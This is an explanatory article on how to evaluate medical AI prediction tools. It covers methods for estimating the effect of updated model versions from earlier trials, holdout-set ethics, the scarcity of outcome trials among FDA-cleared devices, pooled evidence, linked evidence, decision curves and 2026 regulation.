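A trial measures the effect of one version of a model, and developers may replace that version before the results appear. The Kenyan clinics' tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the trial's results came out in June 2026. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a trial often takes several years from design to publication, so few organisations could run a new trial for every update.

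A more accurate version of a model can have a worse effect on outcomes, so checking a new version's accuracy does not show what effect deploying it will have. In the simulation from *Just Trial Once*, for example, 48% of patients survive with the more accurate of two new models and 71% with the less accurate one.

Three proposals use an old trial to estimate the effect of a new version of a model. Researchers can run the new version on the old trial's patient data to get its predictions, but they cannot observe how those patients would have fared if it had been used. Each proposal therefore needs an assumption that links the old outcomes to the new version.

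### Reusing patients for whom the versions agree

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, assume that if two versions make the same prediction for a patient, the patient's expected outcome is the same with either. Their design, called BRIDGE, suits trials in which a model picks out high-risk patients and researchers randomly assign those patients to an intervention or usual care. To test a new version, researchers reuse the old results for patients whom both versions flag, and concentrate recruitment on patients whom only the new version flags. The estimated effect is

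c × (effect among patients both versions flag) + (1 − c) × (effect among patients only the new version flags)

where c is the share of the new version's high-risk patients whom the old version also flags.

The saving depends on c, so Nercessian and colleagues measured it for pairs of real models, using the 5% of cases that each model rated most at risk. The overlap was 47% for two models that predict breast cancer from mammograms, 50% for two that predict serious heart problems from ECGs, and 65% for two sepsis models. The overlap was only 2.5% when the older mammogram model had learned to rate breast density instead of cancer risk.

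They then simulated a trial of extra MRI scans for women whom the newer mammogram model rates as high-risk. A completely new trial would need 20,392 women. If an equally large trial of the older model had already been completed, researchers could reuse data from 9,503 women and recruit the other 10,889, saving about $2.9 million in scans. But the two trials would share nearly half their data, so a lucky result among the shared women would favour both models.

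Old results are not a fair substitute for new ones if care changes between the trials. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that prevents some breast cancers. If more high-risk women now take it, the women a model flags today will have fewer cancers than those the same model flagged years ago. The definition of an outcome can change too, as the international definition of sepsis did in 2016. BRIDGE comes with a checklist for comparing the two trials' patients, outcomes, interventions and use of the model.

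The simulated trial estimates the effect of MRI on the women the model selects, not the effect of deploying the model. The trial's protocol determines who gets a scan, so clinicians' opinions of the model hardly matter. Nercessian and colleagues say the method also works for trials that randomise use of the model itself, but for those trials they have to assume that clinicians follow the old and new versions equally.

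### A range instead of a single estimate

BRIDGE still requires new patients. Without them, researchers have no data on what happens when the new version gives a patient a prediction that no similar patient received in the old trial. They can still calculate the range in which the effect must lie, which statisticians call partial identification. One example is the bounds on how many errors the bail formula would have made in Dane County.

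Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two versions make the same predictions for 90% of patients, and that 80% of those patients survived in the old trial. If outcomes are equal where predictions agree, the survivors in this group would make up 0.9 × 80% = 72% of all patients with the new version. The other 10% of patients could all die or all survive, so overall survival would be between 72% and 82%. Survival in the control group was 74%, so the new version could be better or worse than having no model.

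The width of this range is the share of patients on whom the two versions disagree. Enrolling more patients in the old trial would have narrowed a confidence interval, but not this range, which is too wide to be useful for many real effects. For example, the Taiwanese ECG alerts prevented about seven deaths per 1,000 patients, so the range would be narrower than that effect only if an updated version agreed with the old one on more than 99.3% of patients.

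### Allowing for trust in the model

Clinicians who have seen a model raise many false alarms may ignore it even when it is right, so the same alert for the same patient can have a different effect when it comes from a different model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst) therefore assumes that, for a given patient and output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome, rather than that matching predictions lead to equal outcomes. It also assumes that when a model raises no alert, clinicians act as if they had no model, which lets researchers use data from the control group.

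Under these assumptions, outcomes in the old trial set a limit on outcomes with the new version. If the new version performs better than the old one, patients who would get an alert from both should do at least as well as they did in the trial. If it performs worse, those patients should do no better than they did in the trial. The trial sets no limit on outcomes for patients who get an alert from the new version but were not flagged by any tested model.

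In the simulation, ignoring sampling error, this method puts survival between 36% and 62.5% with the more accurate model and between 70% and 82.5% with the less accurate one. Because the ranges do not overlap, we can tell that survival is higher with the less accurate model, even though neither model was in the simulated trial. The range is wider for the more accurate model because that model flags the patients most likely to fall ill, and no model in the trial had flagged them.

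### Using correct and incorrect predictions

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues added the assumption that, for the same patient, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also revised the assumption about trust. Trusting a model more helps when it is right but hurts when it is wrong, and clinicians may trust it more for some kinds of patients than others.

Suppose that in the worked example the versions disagree in two ways. For 5% of patients, the new version is right and the old one was wrong, and their mean outcome was 0.60. They should do at least that well with the new version. For another 5%, the new version is wrong and the old one was right, and their mean was 0.90. They should do no better than that:

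| Patients | Share | Mean with the old version | Possible mean with the new version | Contribution to the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions agree | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Only the new version is right | 5% | 0.60 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Only the old version is right | 5% | 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.045 |
| All | 100% | 0.795 | 0.75 to 0.815 | 0.75 to 0.815 |

The whole range is now above the control mean of 0.74, so the new version is better than no model. It could still be better or worse than the old version, because the old version's mean of 0.795 lies inside the range.

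Data from the control group could narrow the range further. Suppose the new version's mistake in the third row is failing to raise an alert. If clinicians then act as they would without a model, those patients should fare like similar patients in the control group. If the mean outcome for those similar patients was 0.70, the third-row patients contribute 0.035, and the range becomes 0.785 to 0.805.

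Without that extra step, the conclusion that the new version helps is fragile. If clinicians trusted the new version less, and the mean among the 90% fell from 0.80 to 0.78, the lower end of the range would be 0.732, below the control mean. Sampling error also makes the conclusion less certain. By the Kenyan trial's sample-size formula, about 920 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the old version's benefit, a rise from 0.74 to 0.795. Showing that the lower end of the new version's range, 0.75, is above 0.74 would take about 30,000 per group.

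Zhang and colleagues tried their method in a simulation that used people's characteristics and risk scores from the Dane County bail trial. The outcome ran from 0 to 1 and combined attendance at court with a penalty for requiring bail. In the simulated trial, an alert told judges about the 28% of people with the highest scores. The researchers then calculated ranges for two systems that the trial had not tested:

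| New system | People flagged | Range | True value | Width of range | Width with Chen and Oberst's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, lower threshold | 80% | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| New scores, same threshold | 46% | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The improvement came mainly from the assumption about correct predictions. But the researchers simulated the judges' decisions and people's attendance at court, and they programmed the simulated judges to give more weight to alerts from a more precise model. The simulation therefore shows how much the method can narrow a range when its assumptions are roughly true, but not whether real judges or doctors behave that way.

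### Testing the assumptions and finding where they fail

A trial with at least two models can provide evidence against these assumptions. To test the assumption about trust, researchers look at patients for whom both models gave the same output. If those patients did worse with the better-performing model, the assumption is false. To test the assumption about correct predictions, researchers check whether patients for whom one model was right and the other wrong did better with the wrong one. Testing whether "no alert" is the same as "no model" requires only one model and a control group. In the Kaiser study, for example, patients who never reached the alert threshold had about the same risk of death with and without the system, which is consistent with this assumption.

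Passing these tests does not prove the assumptions. The tests compare averages, so they could miss cases where a correct prediction helps most patients but harms a few. If the trial was small, they could miss harm even when patients are worse off on average. The assumptions also have to hold for the new version, which was not in the trial.

Some correct predictions cause harm, as in the radiotherapy example and in the overdiagnosis of breast cancer. The assumption that "no alert" changes nothing can also fail if staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance or spend their time on flagged patients instead. Clinicians who learned to ignore the old version may also keep ignoring the new one because they don't notice that it is better.

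Zhang and colleagues' method also requires that predictions do not change the label, the correct answer that researchers judge them against. This is reasonable for diagnosis, since a patient has pneumonia whether or not the software detects it. It fails when an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose the old version warned of sepsis, prompt treatment prevented it, and the new version gives no alert for the same patient. Because the records show no sepsis, the new version appears to have corrected a false alarm. The method then assumes that the patient would do at least as well without the alert, although the patient would have developed sepsis. Retraining a model on records altered in this way causes errors for the same reason.

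Labels can also be missing. In the bail simulation, the label was whether someone would miss court if released without bail. A real court never learns this about people who had to post bail. When the researchers hid those labels in another experiment, the range widened from 0.14 to 0.20 but still contained the true value.

All three proposals depend on knowing when two versions agree, which is harder to tell with language models. Fosset and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers could compare versions of the Kenyan tool by the green, yellow or red mark each gave, but two red alerts might contain different advice.

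### Planning a trial with updates in mind

Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models at once in a cluster randomised trial. The models should flag different patients and vary in performance, within reason. A later version is then more likely to match a tested model for any given patient, and researchers can test the assumptions. Clinicians would soon ignore a model that raises an alert for everyone, so including one to cover every case would teach researchers little about alerts from a good model. Testing more models also makes each group smaller and every comparison less precise.

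Fosset and colleagues suggest learning from platform trials, which keep running while researchers add new groups and drop old ones. Researchers could add an updated model as a new group without setting up a new trial. Whatever the design, they need to save the input data for each prediction so they can run later versions on the same patients. Nercessian and colleagues also advise recording details that could make old patients unrepresentative, such as the type of scanner and any preventive drugs.

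Researchers could also randomise only the patients on whom the old and new versions disagree, assigning each patient to one version. In the worked example, these patients had a mean outcome of 0.75 with the old version. If the new version raised it to 0.80, the mean among all patients would rise by only 0.005, and a trial of everyone would need about 100,000 patients per group to detect the change. A trial limited to disagreements would need about 1,100 per group, although researchers would have to run both versions on about 22,000 patients to find them. This design would miss any change in how clinicians respond to predictions on which the versions agree.

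### Keeping a small group without the model

A health service can avoid relying on old data by permanently withholding the model's output for a small random group of patients, called a holdout set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this mainly as a way to collect records unaffected by the model for use in retraining. Its example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin, based on their risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors would treat women in the holdout set according to best practice without the score.

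The group should be neither too small nor too large. Its best size minimises

(harm per person without a score) × n + (harm per person from an imperfect score) × (N − n)

where N is everyone and n is the number held out. The second kind of harm shrinks as n grows, because developers have more records for training the next score. In this invented example, N is 100,000, going without a score causes one extra case of illness per 100 people, and a score trained on n people causes 2.5/n extra cases per person:

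| People held out | Extra cases among them | Extra cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 248 | 258 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 48 | 98 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 10 | 210 |

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a random holdout set can also measure the model's effect, much as a trial does. It measures the effect of whichever version is in use, without assumptions about how similar versions are. However, a holdout set large enough for retraining may be too small to measure the effect. If 4.4% of patients have an event without the model and 4.2% with it, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, but a holdout set of 5,000 would estimate it with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate clinicians treat the holdout set, where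 that is ethical, to prevent contamination.

The main objection to a holdout set is that doctors should use any information that could help their patient. Trials usually rest on equipoise, or uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a holdout set normally lacks equipoise once the model's effect is known, because withholding a helpful model harms patients and there is no reason to use an unhelpful one. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, which would bias both the retrained model and any estimate of its effect.

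Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set confines the harm to a few people, whereas a score that has become inaccurate harms patients throughout the population. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. For Chislett and colleagues, whether a holdout set is acceptable depends on how soon and how badly patients could suffer. They think one could be justifiable for Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency admissions over a year and is only one of many things a GP considers. They call a holdout set for Epic's sepsis model a gross violation of research ethics, because those patients are already in hospital and may need treatment within minutes.

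An update can bring back some of the uncertainty that makes randomisation ethical, since evidence that the old version helped does not show that the new one does. If the range calculated for the new version from the old trial extends below the control mean, doctors do not know whether the new version is better than no model. But they could still give patients the old version, so randomising patients between the two versions is easier to justify than leaving some without either.

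## When accuracy evidence is enough and when a trial is needed

Few medical AI tools have had a trial that measured how patients fared. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Only 3 (0.2%) had a trial with a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. How concerning this is depends on how many of the devices need such a trial.

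### How devices reach the market

Most AI devices count as moderate-risk and generally go through the 510(k) process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but does not normally have to run a prospective trial. Novel devices with no equivalent on the market can take the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. About 97% of AI devices use 510(k), according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*.

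Suppose a company's software marks possible tumours on lung scans as accurately as its predicate, the already marketed product it is compared with. If the predicate itself reached the market by matching an earlier product, there may be no evidence from any product in the chain that marking scans this way helps patients.

The census probably missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified trials mainly by scanning the FDA's public 510(k) summaries for registration numbers, but a summary written at clearance cannot include a trial that began later. They also searched a database of medical papers for device and manufacturer names alongside words such as "mortality", but this search could miss papers that do not name the product prominently.

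These gaps seem to matter. The census lists no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, although it cites the Swedish breast screening trial. Either that trial's software was not on the FDA's list or the search missed it. In cardiovascular care alone, Ong and colleagues found at least 16 randomised AI trials each conducted in a single country outside the United States, though some of those tools may not be sold in the United States. The census also overcounts prospective trials, because it classifies 4 of its 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

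Outcome trials are still clearly rare. Even if the census had missed nine out of ten devices with such a trial, the true number would be 30, or about 2%. IntuitionLabs cites a separate review of 691 devices, in which data from a randomised trial were reported for 1.6%.

The low figure is not unique to AI, however. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, point out that researchers rarely run randomised trials of any kind of diagnostic test. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of other devices and did not separate software that makes decisions from software that assists a doctor. A program that measures the size of the heart may not need the same evidence as one that decides who sees a cardiologist.

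### What a pooled result says about one tool

Heart and circulatory disease is one of the better-studied areas. Ong and colleagues reviewed 31 randomised trials, and AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of them. Most of these outcomes were process measures, such as the time taken to assess a scan. The main outcome was death, a new vascular event or the return of a disease in only three trials, and results were better with AI in all three.

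The researchers also pooled results from several trials. A pool is a weighted average:

log(pooled risk ratio) = Σ wᵢ × log(risk ratioᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of trial i, which is larger for more precise results. For major cardiac events, the pooled analysis combined three trials with 23,218 patients. These events occurred in 3.2% of patients with AI and 4.3% without it. The pooled risk ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96), which corresponds to about 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients.

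Two of the three trials tested software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, and the third tested a system that supports doctors treating strokes. The stroke trial had about 93% of the patients, and its own estimate was also 0.74. Its outcome measure included new strokes as well as heart attacks and vascular deaths, so many of the pooled "cardiac" events were probably strokes.

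A pooled result like this is weak evidence about any one tool. Suppose the stroke trial had 95% of the weight, and the other 5% came from a heart-scan tool that raised its patients' risk by 20%. The pooled ratio would still be 0.76. A hospital choosing a heart-scan tool should look at the trials of that tool. For a hospital considering a fourth product, the pooled result shows only that some AI tools may prevent vascular events.

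Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for cardiac events and as low or very low for every other pooled outcome. Leaving out any one of the three trials made the result non-significant. This is partly because their method gives very wide intervals when only two trials remain, but it also shows how little evidence the estimate rests on.

The pooled analysis of heart failure diagnoses combined the British stethoscope trial with three others. The pooled ratio was 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14), and results varied widely between trials. Without the stethoscope trial, the ratio was 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85) and the results were consistent. The average of all four trials therefore doesn't describe the effect of the stethoscope, which most practices hardly used, or of the other tools.

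Some reviewers refuse to pool results for this reason. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials, 40 of them with positive results. It did not pool even the six trials of colonoscopy software, because the products, doctors' experience and patients differed too much. Taj and colleagues declined to combine the COMPOSER and TREWS estimates for sepsis because the two studies had different estimands. They would consider pooling once three randomised trials of comparable systems report the same outcome.

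Of the 54 trials, 40 were positive, but many of those measured something other than health, and trials with disappointing results may never be published. The 74% success rate therefore can't be taken as the chance that a new tool will help patients.

### The case for requiring outcome evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue for judging AI tools by their effect on patients, partly because a tool's accuracy on stored data may not even predict its accuracy in use.

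One example is software that detects structural heart disease from an ECG. Developers can check its answers only in patients who also had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs about 20 times as much as an ECG. Doctors order that scan when they suspect a problem, but the software would be most useful for patients nobody suspects of having one. Suppose it detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 20% of the scanned patients have the disease, 67% of those it flags will have it. If only 5% of everyone with an ECG has the disease, the figure falls to 30%, and most of the people scanned because of a flag will be healthy.

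Joshi and colleagues want developers to start with the outcome they hope to improve and work backwards to the task, the data and the model. They do not expect a trial of every candidate model. Developers can first reject weak models with a silent trial, or with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past treatment to estimate how patients would fare if staff followed the model. Joshi and colleagues also want hospitals to monitor both patients' outcomes and the model's accuracy after deployment.

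The trials in Kenyan clinics and British general practices support them, because encouraging earlier results on errors or accuracy did not lead to a clear improvement in the main outcome.

### The case against a trial every time

Outcome trials are slow and expensive, and there are too many products to test them all. The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries by 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization*. Testing each one in a 10,000-patient trial would require about 16 million participants.

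For rare outcomes, a trial of 10,000 patients would be far too small. If one patient in 1,000 dies and a tool prevents a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 1.5 million patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The company would probably be selling a different version of the tool by the time the trial finished.

Waiting for a trial can also lead to preventable deaths. Suppose a tool would prevent one death per 1,000 patients, and 100,000 patients a year could use it. Keeping it off the market during a three-year trial would result in 300 more deaths. If the tool instead caused one extra death per 1,000 patients, the same delay would prevent 300 deaths. The argument against waiting is therefore strongest when there is already good reason to think the tool helps.

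A trial need not delay deployment, because a stepped-wedge trial can run while hospitals install the tool in turn. As with updated models, a trial can also be smaller if it randomises only patients for whom the old and new tests disagree. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* examines this design.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring evidence in stages. Companies would test accuracy on diverse stored data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and complete an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. A device could therefore reach patients before its outcome trial ends.

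But 2,000 patients are too few for many outcomes. In the Taiwanese ECG trial, 4.3% of the control group died. At that death rate, a trial with 1,000 patients per group could reliably detect a reduction only if deaths fell to about 2.1% or lower. The Taiwanese trial had eight times as many patients and only just detected a reduction from 4.3% to 3.6%. A fixed minimum could therefore produce many inconclusive trials, which companies might present as evidence of safety.

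Sources also disagree about whether companies have a financial reason to run trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that insurers pay for FDA-cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. According to *Enhancing patient outcomes*, a paper on radiology AI, most insurers and other payers tend to want evidence of better outcomes, while hospitals are more willing to infer better outcomes from a change in treatment.

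### Linking accuracy to a proven treatment

The strongest argument against requiring a trial in every case is that some trials would repeat what doctors already know. If a treatment works and a new test finds more of the patients who need it, researchers can combine the two findings, an approach called linked evidence, instead of following patients from test to outcome.

*Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods of seven national agencies that advise health systems on new technology. All seven preferred direct evidence from studies that follow patients from test to outcome, and considered accuracy insufficient on its own. Where direct evidence was missing, agencies in Britain, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands allowed linked evidence. The German agency might commission a new study instead. None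 of the agencies' guidance covered what to do when linked and direct evidence conflict.

The calculation multiplies the steps together:

net effect = extra cases treated × benefit per case − all extra people treated × harm per person

In this invented example, new software tests 100,000 people and finds 1,000 more true cases of a heart condition, along with 2,000 more false alarms. Doctors treat 80% of both groups. Treatment halves the risk of a stroke but causes equally serious harm in 0.5% of the people who receive it:

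| | Extra cases resemble earlier trial patients | Extra cases are milder |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke risk without treatment | 10% | 2% |
| Extra true cases treated | 800 | 800 |
| Strokes prevented | 40 | 8 |
| People harmed, including false alarms | 12 | 12 |
| Net result | 28 fewer serious events | 4 more serious events |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, and the treatment cuts stroke risk by the same proportion. The benefit turns into harm only because the extra patients were at lower risk to begin with.

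Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, set out when a link of this kind is sound. The table applies their conditions to software that alerts doctors to an ECG pattern typical of a major heart attack, and to MRI used in women with breast cancer to look for additional tumours that ordinary scans miss.

| Condition | Heart attack on an ECG | Extra tumours on MRI |
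|---|---|---|
| The test finds more cases, or finds them sooner | Yes | Yes |
| Staff change treatment because of it | Yes, treatment starts sooner | Yes, some women have more extensive surgery |
| The extra cases are dangerous enough to treat | Yes | Unclear |
| Treatment works in them as it did in earlier trials | Yes, those trials selected patients by the same ECG pattern | Unclear |
| Benefits outweigh harm from false alarms | Probably, since a doctor can check the ECG before treatment | Unclear, since some women have needless biopsies or mastectomies |

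The heart attack software meets the conditions. The usual treatment reopens the blocked artery with a balloon and works better the sooner it happens. Ong and colleagues' review includes a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients in which AI shortened the time from arrival to this treatment by 14 minutes. A hospital can reasonably expect some benefit without a further trial that counts deaths, although the link between earlier treatment and better results does not show how large the benefit is.

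For MRI, Staub and colleagues recommend randomised trials of treatment in the women whose benefit is uncertain. The benefit of treatment is also uncertain whenever a more sensitive test finds milder disease. Staub, Lord and colleagues' *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* gives the example of a CT scan that finds less severe blood clots in the lungs than an older scan does. The same uncertainty applies to the extra cancers found in the Swedish screening trial, because some of them may never have caused symptoms.

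Accuracy evidence can be enough when a new test finds the same patients as the old one but raises fewer false alarms, provided that staff respond to both tests in the same way. Better accuracy is then easier to link to better outcomes, because nobody has to guess how well treatment works in a new kind of patient, and the people who avoid unnecessary treatment benefit directly.

A trial is needed when any of the conditions is in serious doubt. For AI tools, the doubt is often about how staff will respond. Sometimes a small trial that measures treatment decisions can resolve it, and existing treatment trials can supply the rest of the evidence. If the tool also brings a new kind of patient into treatment, or its advice covers so many medical conditions that no single treatment follows from it, the trial has to measure outcomes.

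### What decision-curve analysis adds

Without a trial, researchers can still check whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm under stated assumptions. Joshi and colleagues contrast the AUC with measures of this kind and cite decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It calculates net benefit at a range of risk thresholds:

net benefit = (correct flags ÷ N) − (false alarms ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

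N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which someone would act. This threshold determines how much weight false alarms get. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% is willing to treat nine people unnecessarily to treat one who needs it, so each false alarm subtracts one-ninth of what a correct flag adds.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 patients, in which a model flags 400 of the 500 who will have a serious event and raises 1,600 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.16 ÷ 9, or about 0.022. That is worth the same as 222 correct flags per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. Other thresholds change both the flags and the weight:

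| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Net benefit of the model, per 10,000 | Net benefit of treating everyone, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 480 | 3,520 | 408 | 306 |
| 10% | 400 | 1,600 | 222 | −556 |
| 25% | 200 | 300 | 100 | −2,667 |

Treating nobody always scores zero. The model beats both alternatives at all three thresholds, so a standard decision curve would favour using it. The AUC could not have shown this, because it does not account for how bad a false alarm is.

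But the calculation assumes that staff treat everyone the model flags and nobody else. In the example, clinicians without the model would already treat 240 of the patients who need treatment and nobody who doesn't, so usual care scores 240 at the 10% threshold, more than the model's 222. With the model, clinicians act on half of the remaining alerts, so they treat 320 patients who need treatment and 800 who don't, for a score of 320 − 800 ÷ 9, or 231. Deployment therefore lowers the score slightly, from 240 to 231, although the decision curve favoured the model.

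That verdict depends on the weight given to false alarms. With a 5% threshold, each false alarm counts as one-nineteenth of a correct flag, and the same treatment decisions would score 278 with the model and 240 without it. Net benefit is useful because it makes this value judgement explicit, but it can't be used to determine how many patients the staff will treat.

### What researchers should report

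CONSORT-AI, a set of guidelines for reports of randomised trials, has 14 items specific to AI. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they tested, what input data it accepted, how they handled poor-quality data, how people worked with it and what errors it made. DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when researchers first try a tool in live care on a small scale. It concentrates on safety, how people use the tool and how the tool fits into their work.

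Ong and colleagues found that the typical cardiovascular trial reported 57% of the items in the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines, and none reported them all. Researchers often left out the version of the algorithm, so readers cannot tell whether the result applies to the product now on sale. A trial could report every item and still not measure health, because the guidelines cover how researchers describe a study, not which outcome they choose.

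### Where regulators stand in 2026

The FDA still reviews accuracy but does not generally require outcome trials. On 1 April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology AI devices from 510(k) review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The decision matters because companies are releasing so many radiology AI devices; the FDA cleared at least 255 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

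Some decision-support software is not subject to this review because US law does not class it as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA reissued its interpretation of the criteria on 6 January. One criterion is that the software must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Only a study of users can show how often professionals actually do this review.

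In a discussion paper in August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It raises the idea of assessing these devices somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* reports that the FDA cited studies proposing licensing examinations, supervised practice and regular re-evaluation. An examination alone would have the same weakness as accuracy evidence, because it would test the device without its users. In the Oxford trial, chatbots did much better alone than people did with their help. Supervised practice could reveal such a gap if assessors measured what users did.

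The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Those are sensible grounds for deciding how much evidence to require, though a low-risk tool may still have no benefit.

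The FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Many people with depression or anxiety improve over time without treatment, so Limbic could not tell from its users' records alone how much the calls helped. It would also need data on similar people who did not receive the calls, ideally chosen at random.
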